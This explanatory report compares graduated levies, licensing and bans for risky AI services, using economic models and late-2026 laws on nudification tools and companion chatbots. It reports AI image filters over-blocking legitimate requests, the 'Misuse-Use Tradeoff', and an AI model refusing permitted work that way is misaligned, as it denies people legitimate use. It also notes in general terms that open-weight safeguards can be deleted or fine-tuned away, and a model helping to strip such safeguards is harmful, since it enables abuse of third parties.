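# Graduated levies or bans for risky AI services, and the move to unregulated providers

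## What levies, bans and displacement mean for AI services

Some services built on artificial intelligence (AI) do harm that neither their sellers nor their users pay for. To reduce this harm, a government can ban the service, restrict it to approved sellers or users, or leave it on open sale with a levy that rises with the danger. Under each policy, some users will switch to a seller in another country or a model on their own computer, and the harm they do or suffer there counts too. Which policy leaves the least harm depends on how many users switch, what they switch to, and the kind of service.

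"Nudification" websites turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture of them. One man did this to photographs of 80 Minnesota women, many of them acquaintances of one of the victims, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). The site's owner and its user both get what they want from the transaction, but the women are not party to it.

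If a state bans an AI image site, the seller must close it, block local visitors or rebuild the tool so that it refuses banned requests. Paying users can give up or look for a foreign site that ignores the ban. The ban doesn't affect someone who has already downloaded an image model and runs it at home, because that person doesn't need a seller. Only a law against making such images would apply to them, and the police would first have to learn that the images exist.

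A licence would let the seller carry on under conditions, most obviously proof that the person in the photograph agrees. A customer with a consenting partner could still buy, but the man with 80 photographs would face the same choice as under a ban. The home user would again be unaffected.

Under a levy of a dollar a picture, the seller would stay open and raise the price, and some casual users would drop out. The man who wants 80 pictures would pay $80 more and get them. The home user would pay nothing, since there is no sale to tax. The treasury could pass the money to the women, but it would still have sold permission for the act. That result is uncomfortable, but it owes more to this kind of harm than to levies in general. If a chatbot keeps lonely people talking half the night, a charge that makes them or the seller think again is much easier to defend.

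### The terms

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the women's distress, an externality. An internality is a cost to the buyer's own later self that the buyer gives too little weight when choosing. Someone who pays for a companion app, drifts away from friends and bitterly regrets it a year later has suffered an internality, but someone who foresaw all of that and still preferred the app has not, even if others think they chose badly. Outsiders find it hard to tell these cases apart, which is one reason people disagree about taxing or banning things that mainly hurt their users.

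The textbook remedy for an externality is a corrective (Pigouvian) tax, equal to the harm that each unit of the activity does to others. Suppose a month of some service costs $10 and does $4 of harm to outsiders. A $4 tax raises the price to $14. A user who values the month at $12 stops, while a user who values it at $30 continues, and the benefit exceeds the full cost, including the harm to outsiders. A ban would stop both users. The argument for the tax holds only if the harm can be given a figure and money can make up for it. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for AI taxes on several grounds in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, but concede that harms to rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poor candidates.

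A graduated levy is a charge on a legal service whose rate rises with the service's measured or presumed risk. It is looser than a corrective tax in the strict sense, because the rate need not equal the harm and its designers may also count harm to the user, which a corrective tax leaves out. The tax base is the quantity on which the state charges the levy, such as revenue or subscriptions. Licensed access means that only approved providers may supply the service, or only verified users may have it, subject to conditions. A ban, or prohibition, means that nobody may supply the service, or that a whole class of people, such as children, may not have it.

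Unlicensed supply is everything that escapes these rules, including offshore sellers, resellers, modified models and models that people run at home. The displacement share is the fraction of former or would-be legal use that moves to unlicensed supply after a restriction. The channelling rate is the share of all use, or of all spending, that stays with licensed suppliers.

An invented example shows how the displacement share and the channelling rate differ. A legal service has 1,000 users and no unlicensed rivals. After a levy, 800 stay, 150 quit and 50 go offshore, so the displacement share is 5% and the channelling rate is 800 out of 850, or about 94%. After a ban, 700 quit and 300 go offshore, so the displacement share is 30%. The channelling rate is zero, as it would be under any complete ban, however well the ban worked, so it is no use for judging bans. If analysts measure the channelling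 rate by spending, it also leaves out people who run a free AI model at home.

Neither measure is enough to decide whether 850 or 300 remaining users is the better outcome. That also requires the harm ratio, which is the harm per unit of use in unlicensed supply divided by the harm per unit in licensed supply.

### How AI reaches its users

There are three routes, and they differ in what the company behind the model can see and stop.

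With an app or a website, the company runs the model on its own machines. Every request is tied to an account or at least to a visit, so the company can refuse a request, check a result before showing it, close the account or ask for proof of age. A paid programming interface (an API) lets another firm's software send requests to the same machines, and that firm pays by volume. The company still sees the requests and results and knows which firm is paying, but it usually does not know who the end users are. If a nudification site uses the company's model through an API, the company can cut the site off, but it has to rely on the site to check visitors' ages.

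The remaining route is to download an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers produced by its training, and anybody with suitable hardware can download, run and alter those of an open-weight model. The developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used, and cannot recall it.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is an early analysis of what happens to safeguards when people have full access to a model. A developer can filter prompts and outputs, check customers against lists of known scammers, and keep a database of outputs so that the police can trace a text to its author. These safeguards may all depend on users reaching the model through an interface. People with full access can probably switch them off, and in early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion they could do so by deleting a few lines of code. Leaving harmful material out of the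 training data still offers some protection after the weights are released, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images for that reason. But people who can alter a model can also train it further, and the usual result is an uncensored model, meaning an open-weight model changed so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Filters also block some legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image tool at the time blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. They call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces abuse. This can also contribute to displacement, because people whose requests are blocked without good reason have a legitimate motive to try an uncensored model.

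A levy can be charged fairly easily on the first two routes, because users pay a subscription or a metered bill. A free download involves no payment to tax. But many people lack the hardware or the patience to run an open-weight model themselves, so they use one through a website that somebody else operates. A state can license, tax or prosecute that operator like any other seller, at least if the operator is within its borders.

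### Who bears the harm

The choice between a levy and a ban on a risky service depends mostly on who bears the harm and how bad a single case can get.

Tools for making sexual images without consent seriously harm an identifiable person other than the user, often for years. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such material in its recitals as sexual violence and abuse, in particular against women. Sexual images of children are the worst material in this group. A corrective tax would take the user's benefit into account, but that benefit carries little moral weight because the user intends the act that causes the harm.

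Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or a lover. The person at risk is usually the user, and the same product comforts many others, so a clumsy rule could hurt a great many people. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* cites a finding by the American Psychological Association that 49% of adults speak with AI as if it were a friend. Still, the harm to users can be grave, and lawmakers who restrict these products for children regularly forbid them to encourage self-harm.

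Help with fraud and with breaking into computers hurts strangers, mostly through lost money and stolen data. But a model that finds a hole in a program helps both intruders and the engineers trying to fix it, and a model that writes convincing emails to strangers helps both salespeople and fraudsters. A levy would do little to deter criminals and would fall mainly on legitimate users. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell put the cost of 750 words from an OpenAI model at $0.002. At that rate, a thousand fraudulent letters of that length cost $2. A levy of ten times the price would raise the bill to $22, which one successful fraud would repay many times over.

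Help with biological or chemical weapons is a separate case because one success could kill a very large number of people, and no levy revenue could compensate for that. Such requests are rare, and a higher price would deter few of the people who make them in earnest. A second barrier applies wherever the model runs. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, a toxin's design is dangerous only to the extent that someone can produce and distribute the toxin, and much of the export control around chemical weapons works by restricting the ingredients.

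Users' willingness to move to unregulated providers probably also differs across these services. A fraudster has a financial reason to look for unlicensed providers and some practice in finding them. A fourteen-year-old who loses access to a chatbot may switch to another app from the store or stop using chatbots.

### What governments do in late 2026

Governments have gone furthest in restricting AI services that produce sexual images. The European Union has adopted two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). They amend the AI Act, the Union's general AI law of 2024, and cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and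 reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification and reasonable safeguards are missing. General image generators therefore stay legal as long as their makers take precautions. Even a tool built for intimate images may remain on the market if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, so the ban on intimate images contains something close to a licence condition.

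Under recital 12, providers that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface could be expected to track and report methods of misuse, while the corrective steps expected of others depend on how they released the system, including as open source. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers in other countries when people use the output in the Union. The Act does not cover home users in the same way, because its definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. Its older prohibitions, including those on social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, mostly concern authorities and businesses.

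Britain has legislated against both non-consensual intimate images and the tools that generate them. Since 29 June 2026, under the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who makes, adapts or supplies such a tool faces up to three years in prison, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. The tool can be a program, electronic information or a service. Separate offences of creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, have applied since 6 February 2026, according to the law firm Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. These offences apply to people who create the images with a model at home. Parliament had passed them the previous summer, but it took the controversy over sexualised pictures from Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to bring them into force, according to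 Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

Minnesota passed the first outright ban in the United States, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids the owner of a website or program to let users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, and exempts tools that require technical skill to use. The exemption presumably protects ordinary photo editors, but it may also protect some of the software a determined home user would choose. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while xAI, the company behind Grok, argues that it violates free speech (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

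Laws on companion chatbots usually restrict what children may use and require warnings and safety measures for everyone else. By June 2026 eleven US states had chatbot laws, most of them similar in structure (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). New York went further in October. From 1 January 2027 it will forbid twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including pretending to be human, in chatbots that talk to under-18s. Providers will have to check ages by several methods, at least one of which does not rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A court could order an offending chatbot to shut down (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Connecticut's rules, which start on the same day, bar providers from offering minors any chatbot that could foreseeably engage in romantic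 or erotic interaction (IBTimes UK, *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as a potential ban on providing chatbots to children at all, since a general-purpose assistant might also foreseeably engage in such interaction.

Two measures apply to adults. Illinois and Nevada banned AI from practising as a mental-health professional in 2025, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. In Australia, the lower house passed a bill on 28 October 2026 against chatbots that seek "emotional intimacy" with their users, and the bill then went to the Senate for debate. None of these new prohibitions targets AI help with fraud, intrusion or weapons. Older criminal law covers the acts themselves, and much of the remaining control comes from providers' own filters.

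No government appears to charge a levy that scales with the danger of an AI service, though this conclusion rests on a lack of examples, mainly from the United States. Faivre and Cen, surveying AI taxation in July 2026, describe bills and proposals by Senators Sanders, Kelly and Warren and by the heads of AI companies, most of them meant to share the gains from AI or pay for its side effects. The enacted tax they single out is Virginia's on the electricity that data centres use, and a data centre pays the same per kilowatt-hour whether it serves a tutoring program or a nudification site. Among the laws above, the closest thing to a charge per use is Minnesota's fine of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, with the proceeds earmarked for services to victims of crime. The appeals court's order has suspended the fine along with the rest of the ban.

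## The case for graduated levies

Many economists would consider a levy on a harmful service before they considered a ban. *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), a law review article, starts from their usual view that a corrective tax is the best way to regulate a harmful firm. Its explanations for why regulators seldom use such taxes include administrative problems, interest groups, ideology and regulators' own caution.

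### Pigou's argument

The English economist Arthur Pigou made the case in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the harm that dirty air does to the neighbours, and so makes more smoke than is worthwhile once that harm is counted. A tax equal to the damage makes the owner pay for it. To set the tax, the state has to know how much damage the smoke does, but not whether a filter is cheaper than a shorter working day or how much customers value the goods. The owner and the customers already know these things, and the tax gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

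Faivre and Cen write that an AI company facing such a charge might cut back the taxed activity, replace it with something less harmful, or raise its prices, in which case its customers would cut back instead. Suppose a coding assistant causes $3 of harm a month per customer because intruders misuse it, and a better filter would remove the harm for $1. If the state charges a $3 levy that lapses once the filter works, the company will install the filter. A ban on the assistant would also prevent the harm, but honest programmers would lose the tool. A flat charge on every subscription would give the company no reason to install the filter. Faivre and Cen add that replacing the taxed activity helps only if it lowers total harm and does not just move the harm outside the tax base.

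Much current writing on taxing AI is not about steering behaviour. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), for example, study how governments could raise revenue once AI has transformed the economy, and explicitly leave out taxes designed to change behaviour.

### Limits and bans as tax schedules

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, defended the older preference for corrective taxes at a time when many economists thought quantity limits could be as good or better, depending on the circumstances. They observe that a limit is itself a kind of tax schedule, with no charge up to the limit and a prohibitive charge above it. A ban is a limit of zero, so the state is choosing a schedule whether it taxes, limits or bans. A firm takes every cost into account when the schedule equals the harm it causes. A limit does as well only if it is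 set at the right quantity.

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to make q thousand sales calls a day to strangers. The calls do q² thousand dollars of harm a day to the people called, rising faster than the number of calls because a tenth interruption annoys people more than a first. The company's marginal benefit, or its gain from one more call, is either 12 − q or 24 − q dollars. The company knows which, but the state does not.

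If the state charges a levy of q², the marginal levy is 2q. A company with the lower benefit expands until 12 − q = 2q, at q = 4, where its benefit is 40, the harm is 16 and the net gain is 24. A company with the higher benefit expands until 24 − q = 2q, at q = 8, where its benefit is 160, the harm is 64 and the net gain is 96.

Now suppose the state sets a cap. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, its best single cap is 6. Either company would use the full cap, which means too much calling in one case and too little in the other.

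| Rule | Lower benefit (12 − q) | Higher benefit (24 − q) | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | q = 12, net gain −72 | q = 24, net gain −288 | −180 |
| Ban | q = 0, net gain 0 | q = 0, net gain 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 6 | q = 6, net gain 18 | q = 6, net gain 90 | 54 |
| Levy of q² | q = 4, net gain 24 | q = 8, net gain 96 | 60 |

The ban is far better than doing nothing, but it loses all the value of the calls. The levy does best because the company chooses the quantity using what it knows about its business. Officials can also learn from that choice. When they see a company choose 8, they learn that the calls are valuable to it, whereas under a cap they see 6 whether the value is high or low, and learn nothing. Kaplow and Shavell think this advantage would grow over the years, because the state could keep correcting a tax but would have little information for correcting a limit.

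The result depends on a rate that rises with quantity. The best flat rate would be $16 a call, which would stop the lower-benefit company altogether and yield an average gain of 48, less than the gain under the cap. Martin Weitzman's 1974 argument that limits sometimes beat taxes assumes a flat rate of this kind.

The state will rarely know the harm of an AI service precisely. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging the expected harm, the average of the possible harms weighted by probability. Suppose the calls do either no harm or harm of 2q², with even odds. The expected harm is q², so the levy, the company's choices and the expected gains all stay the same. To prove the general result, Kaplow and Shavell imagine a benevolent dictator who can see the company's costs but knows no more about the harm than anyone else. The dictator would order the quantity that gives the best result after subtracting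 expected harm, and a company that has to pay the expected harm chooses the same quantity. If the harm turns out to be 2q², there will have been too many calls, but no rule made with the same knowledge could have been expected to do better.

A graduated levy can account even for a possible catastrophe. In *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, Kaplow (2010) considers a threshold beyond which damage suddenly grows. If the threshold's position were known, the charge should become infinite at that point, which amounts to a cap. When the position is unknown, averaging over the possibilities gives a charge that rises smoothly. Kaplow also thinks such schedules are easy to run, since income tax already works this way and a government can announce in advance how the rate will change as emissions accumulate.

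That reassurance applies only partly to AI. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a rate that is right this year will be nearly right next year. The harm from an AI service can change with one model release, so a levy on it would need faster revision, perhaps by an automatic rule. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI's effect on wages. It finds that any fixed policy does badly if its designers misjudge that effect, so its rule would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise.

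A ban is still right when even the first unit does more harm than it is worth to the buyer who values it most. If each sales call did $30 of harm, a $30 levy would stop both companies, since neither values any call at more than $24, and a ban would get the same result with less paperwork. A ban is also right when the buyer's benefit deserves no weight, as with sexual images made without consent. A levy is useful because it allows uses that are worth more than the harm they do, and here there are none. Kaplow and Shavell leave administrative costs and politics out of their comparison, and either could make a ban the better choice in a close case.

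Kaplow and Shavell's simplest result also assumes that the harm an activity does is unrelated to how much the firm gains from it. That is reasonable for a pollutant, whose effect on the lungs does not depend on the price of filters, but much less so for some AI services. The customer who would pay most for help breaking into a network may well be the one who will do the most damage, so a levy could drive away students and security hobbyists but not thieves. They say that a suitably altered tax would still work better than a limit in such cases. But the state would need to know how harm and willingness to pay are related, and it has little evidence about this for AI misuse.

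### What it costs to enforce a ban

All of these comparisons assume that people obey the rule. In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), Becker, Murphy and Grossman dropped that assumption and, using illegal drugs as their main example, concluded that a tax could reduce drug use more than a ban.

Their argument starts with many competing sellers who all supply the good at the same cost per unit, so competition keeps the price at that cost. An illegal seller's costs include hiding, seized goods and the risk of punishment. More policing raises these costs and therefore the price. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. If costs rise by Δc per cent, purchases change by eΔc per cent and total spending on the good changes by (1 + e)Δc per cent.

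The authors put the price elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5, though they warn that estimates vary a great deal. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in suppliers' costs cuts use by 5% and raises spending by 5%. Buyers who took 100 doses at $10 would take about 95 at $11, and their spending would rise from $1,000 to about $1,045. (The rise is 4.5% rather than 5% because the formula is exact only for very small changes.) Since sellers on average make no profit, the extra money all goes on resources that society uses up in supplying the drug, such as couriers' time, lost shipments and years in prison.

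This sets a high bar for a ban. If policing removes one more $10 dose from the market, the user loses something worth $10 and, with an elasticity of −0.5, sellers' total costs rise by $10. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if the dose would have done more than $20 of harm to other people, even before counting police wages.

A levy raises the price without the waste of a ban, because the money goes to the treasury. Suppose a legal seller can supply a unit for $10, and policing raises an illegal seller's cost to $18. Under a ban the price is $18. If the state legalizes the good and charges a levy of $7.90, the legal price is $17.90, so people buy almost as much as they did under the ban. Illegal sellers cannot match that price, so they close or become legal. The police have few evaders left to chase and need only maintain the threat that makes evasion cost $18. If the state wants a higher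 levy, it can raise the punishment for evasion to match. Becker and colleagues find that, when demand is inelastic (a price elasticity between 0 and −1), the best levy leaves consumption lower than the best drug war would.

Their analysis also explains why a fine per offence, such as the one in Minnesota's suspended nudification law, differs from a levy per use. The two would be similar if a seller could pay a fixed sum for each unit and carry on selling. But fines usually rise steeply for repeat offenders, courts do not enforce an illegal seller's contracts, and some sellers cannot pay. Fines therefore favour sellers who are good at avoiding detection.

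The proof depends on the explicit assumptions that the state can set whatever punishment it needs for underground sellers and that illegality alone does not reduce demand by much.

The assumption about punishment is doubtful for AI. If a foreign site can ignore the law and supply the same service for $11, a levy of more than $1 gives customers a financial reason to switch to it, whatever the domestic police do. When people run the AI on their own computers, there is no seller to punish. Foreign supply also weakens a ban, because the foreign site still charges $11 after the legal sellers have gone, and all of their former customers have a reason to look for it.

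Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence about how legality affects demand "is not clear". AI services could easily differ from drugs in this respect. Many people who would try a face-swapping or nudification tool in an app store might never search for one that the law forbids and the stores have removed. If 100 people would buy the service at $17.90 when it is legal, but only 60 would buy it at $18 when it is not, the ban leaves 40 fewer buyers than the levy.

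Becker and colleagues' pessimistic result for bans comes from inelastic demand, and demand for risky AI services may not be inelastic. When a dozen similar apps compete with free ones, users may readily give up a more expensive app. With an elasticity of −1.5, enforcement that raised suppliers' costs by 10% would cut illegal purchases by 15% and spending on them by 5%. Even then, Becker and colleagues calculate that enforcement is worthwhile only if society values the marginal unit at less than a third of what the user does. Nudification easily meets that condition, but most companion chatbots probably do not.

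The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that a limit can be easier to enforce than a tax. When the police find a forbidden good, they have evidence of a crime, whereas a tax inspector has to prove that somebody did not pay. Becker and colleagues reply that this ignores the cost of finding and punishing illegal producers. Glaeser and Shleifer's point has some force for AI. An official can establish in minutes that a nudification site exists and works, but would have to audit its sales to charge it a levy on each picture.

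### Proposals for AI

Supporters of levies on AI hope, among other things, to pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen point out that many AI laws depend on monitoring, audits and expert staff that lack steady funding. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for federal regulation of their products. Faivre and Cen also note that a US tax bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most regulatory bills cannot. However, unless the law earmarks the money for oversight, it may go to something else.

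The goals of raising revenue and deterring use also conflict. Avi-Yonah (2025) remarks in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because it has eliminated the behaviour it targets. An agency funded by a levy on dangerous services would lose income whenever the levy reduced their use.

Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer, is more interested in giving companies a reason to build safer services. He would score each AI program on indices of harm, such as how often it invents false statements or how much copyrighted material went into it, and set its tax rate by those scores. Officials could revise the indices as the technology changed, which he thinks would work better than the European Union's risk categories and bans. He would charge the tax in the country where the users are, because servers and programmers can move more easily than a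 country's consumers. In principle, a foreign seller would therefore owe as much as a domestic one. But because the tax would be on the program's income, a free or loss-making service would owe little whatever its scores.

In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) rely more on rewards. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

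The philosopher Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, makes the most direct argument for a levy instead of a ban, though for social media rather than chatbots. She argues that bans on under-16s restrict children without changing platforms' incentives, because a platform that complies still runs the same recommendation system for everyone else. She proposes that an independent regulator define categories of harmful content and charge each platform according to the share of items shown to users that fall into those categories. Platforms could lower their bills by demoting such material or slowing its spread, without deleting anything. Her precedents include Britain's levy on sugary drinks, which led manufacturers to change their recipes.

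Her main evidence against bans is that most under-16s in Australia were still using the restricted platforms three months after the country's ban began. That is a serious problem for age bans, but it does not show that a levy on platforms would work, and she acknowledges that nobody has tried one. Because the charge depends on the share of harmful items, a platform could also lower its rate by showing more harmless items, without reducing the amount of harmful material users see. The sugar levy avoids this problem because manufacturers cannot reduce the sugar in a bottle by selling more water.

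A levy might instead fall on the laboratories that develop the most powerful models. In "The AI Trilemma", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sebastian Mallaby proposes a "risk tax" on them. He does not think a tax is enough for the worst dangers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he calls for a federal authority that would test frontier models before release and block any that helped with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He worries that once such a model is open-weight, every criminal organisation can have it. Faivre and Cen make a similar distinction. If harm grows with use, the state can charge close to the user, but if the harm is irreversible, as when a powerful model without safeguards is available without restriction, the charge has to come earlier, at the activity that creates the danger.

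Supporters also expect a levy to leave illegal sellers with fewer customers than a ban would. A security engineer who can buy a capable hacking model at a higher price has little reason to look for an uncensored one, and the provider can still watch for suspicious requests. Avi-Yonah draws a similar lesson from American Prohibition, since the country turned to a fairly heavy tax to discourage drinking after its ban failed. The claim holds only while the levy is smaller than the expense and trouble of switching. Someone who already has a good model on a home computer can switch with almost no money or effort.

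### Taxing a line of development

A ban on a technology can also stop people from improving it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models this with AI in mind. In the model, two ways of building a technology compete, either may prove harmful, and people learn about the harm mainly by using the technology. Once one proves harmful, a regulator can forbid its use, forbid research on it, tax its use, or make those responsible pay for the damage afterwards.

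Suppose each research success adds 2 to the value of a technology, and using it causes harm of 3. After one success the technology does more harm than good, but after two its value is 4 and people should use it. If the regulator bans its use, nobody will do the research needed for the second success, because nobody could sell the result. A tax of 3 keeps the present version off the market but still leaves a reward for improving it. A ban on research alone is the worst of the three policies, because the harmful version stays in use and never improves.

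Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, and the tax at least as well as the ban on use. Liability does well because he assumes that officials can tax only harm that is already known, while a company that expects to pay damages will also consider harm it suspects in the rival technology.

The ranking depends on how bad the harm is. In the example, if the harm were 5, even the improved version would not be worth having. Gans accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for prohibition and that bans are easier to impose than liability. His model has no offshore sellers, so nobody in it can escape the tax or the ban. It is more relevant to whether to let a kind of AI develop than to whether to tax a website whose customers can switch to offshore sellers.

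### Paying before or after the harm

Liability, insurance and levies can all put a price on the same harm, but at different times. Suppose a service has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 million of damage. A levy equal to the expected harm would be $1,000 a year. Under liability, the company would pay nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one, which also averages $1,000 a year. If it buys insurance, it pays a yearly premium of about $1,000 plus the insurer's expenses. An insurer that charges more for riskier services in effect charges a graduated levy, and it stands to lose its own money if it gets the rates wrong.

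Liability is also attractive because the state need not estimate the harm in advance, and the money goes to the people who suffered it. But a company can lose only what it has. If the company in the example owns $50,000, the prospect of a lawsuit costs it $50 a year on average, not $1,000, and it will take too little care. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In Gans's model, this limit prevents liability from producing the best result. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to a law professor's defence of charging in advance, discusses the same problem and the role of compulsory liability insurance. If the law requires the company to insure for the full $1 million, it again faces an average cost of $1,000 a year.

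Avi-Yonah's plan could weaken liability. To tax AI programs separately from their owners, he would encourage companies to place each program in a corporate shell, and he notes that companies once used such shells to limit their asbestos liability. He accepts this risk partly because he thinks lawsuits are slow. The case over Google's scanning of library books took ten years, and few people whom a chatbot defames can afford to sue.

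Penalties after the event may also discourage firms from investing in responsible innovation. In the model of *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a firm decides how much to invest, knowing that a regulator can later investigate it, fine it or ban its product. When the regulator uses these powers efficiently after the fact, it deters the investment, so it has to depart from the efficient rule to encourage it.

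For the largest dangers, charging a levy in advance has a clear advantage over liability. No company or insurer could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a small fraction of the harm. A levy can be based on the expected harm instead of the whole loss. If a model creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year, which a large laboratory could afford. But nobody can estimate that probability with much confidence, and the laboratory may know more about it than the state does.

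## The case for prohibition

People can accept Pigou's reasoning and still want to ban an AI service. They may think that its harm rises too steeply or is too uncertain to price, that nobody could pay for the worst outcome, that officials could never collect the levy, or that the state should not sell permission for the act at any price. Supporters of levies have replies to all four arguments, some stronger than others.

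### Steep harm

The classic argument for limits is in Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A planner must set either a price or a quantity for a firm without knowing the firm's costs. With full knowledge, either would give the same result. When costs differ from what the planner expected, both go wrong, but a fixed price lets the quantity vary while a fixed quantity does not. That variation does serious damage if harm rises quickly with quantity, and little if it rises slowly.

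Suppose an AI service calls hospital switchboards to chase appointments for its customers. It places q thousand calls a day, and one more call is worth either 20 − q or 28 − q dollars to the company. The company knows which, but the state knows only that the two are equally likely. Each call makes the lines busier, so the harm one more call does to other callers rises with volume and equals 3q dollars. The expected gain from one more call equals the harm at 6,000 calls a day, where both are $18. The state can cap calls at 6,000 a day or charge $18 for each. Under the charge, the company places 2,000 calls a day if its gain is low and 10,000 if it is high. At 10,000, one more call does $30 of harm, but the company still pays only $18.

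If every call did $18 of harm, however many there were, the levy would be exactly right and the cap would be wrong in both cases. The table gives the average net gain in thousands of dollars a day.

| Harm from one more call | Cap of 6,000 calls | Levy of $18 a call |
|---|---|---|
| 3q dollars | 72 | 56 |
| $18 | 18 | 26 |

In general, the advantage of a levy over a limit is σ²(c − h)/2c², where c is how fast the company's gain per call falls as calls increase, h is how fast the harm per call rises, and σ² is the variance of the gain, which measures the state's uncertainty about it. In the example, σ² is 16 and c is 1, so the formula gives −16 when h is 3 and 8 when h is 0, matching the gaps in the table. A limit is better whenever h is larger than c.

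Weitzman's example of harm that rises steeply is pollution at the level that just makes a river unfit for swimming. He thought it unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases. He also pointed out that setting prices can go much more wrong than setting quantities. If the company's gain from each extra call hardly changes with the number of calls, a small mistake in the levy changes that number enormously.

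A levy does even worse when the company's gain and the harm are high at the same time. Demand for a tool that exploits software flaws would probably peak just after a serious flaw became public, when each use could do the most damage. A flat levy would let use rise at that time.

Kaplow and Shavell reply that the rate need not be flat. A levy of 1.5q² would match the harm in the switchboard example and bring an average gain of 74, slightly more than the cap would. Weitzman accepted that a planner could in principle announce a whole schedule, but set schedules aside as too complicated to use. That objection is somewhat weaker for AI, since companies already charge business customers by metered volume.

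Weitzman's argument supports caps more than outright bans. Even when harm rises steeply with use, the best cap in the example allows 6,000 calls. Help with a biological weapon may do more harm than it is worth from the first few uses, but that is not plausible for most risky AI services.

### When nobody knows the odds

Weitzman assumed that the planner can attach probabilities to the firm's possible costs. Hill (2024) drops that assumption in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*. The paper is about carbon emissions, but its reasoning is general. The planner considers every probability distribution consistent with the science, finds each policy's highest expected cost across those distributions, and picks the policy for which that figure is lowest.

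If the science supports only one probability distribution, Weitzman's comparison applies again. If it supplies only upper and lower bounds on costs, the best quantity limit is never worse than the best tax, and it is strictly better if nobody knows how steeply costs rise, provided the tax leaves some doubt about how much firms will emit. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much of the planner's uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. Hill thinks climate policy is closer to the case where only bounds are known. A lead author of the relevant chapter of the main UN climate report told him that there were no established results on how steeply costs rise.

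The switchboard example shows why a limit does well by this test. Even if the state has no idea whether the company's gain is high or low, a cap of 5,000 calls guarantees a net gain of at least $50,000 a day. No rule could guarantee more, because the worst case is the company with the lower gain, and 5,000 calls is the ideal number for that company. The best flat levy, $16 a call, guarantees only $48,000. But the graduated levy of 1.5q² also guarantees $50,000, and if the gain is high, the net gain is $98,000 under the levy and $90,000 under the cap. Hill compares limits only with single-rate taxes, so his result does not count against a graduated levy.

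Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which shares its title with Weitzman's paper, lets the regulator use any price schedule. The regulator knows how much people want the product and how much harm an average unit does, but not whether the people who want it most are the harmful ones. If it judges every policy by its worst case, the best policy is a ceiling on what each person may have. When each person buys either one unit or none, that means a ban or no rule at all.

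Suppose 100 people subscribe to a hacking assistant, and some of them use it to do $2,000 of harm a month. Half the subscribers value it at $5 a month more than it costs, and half at $30 more. A levy of $20 a month, the average harm per subscriber, would make the first half cancel. If the subscribers doing the harm were all in that half, the harm would end and $1,500 of benefit would remain. If they were all in the other half, the harm would continue, for a net loss of $500. With no rule the loss would be $250, and with a ban it would be zero, so a regulator who wants to avoid the worst case would choose the ban. If the total harm were only $1,000, the same regulator would impose neither a levy nor a ban.

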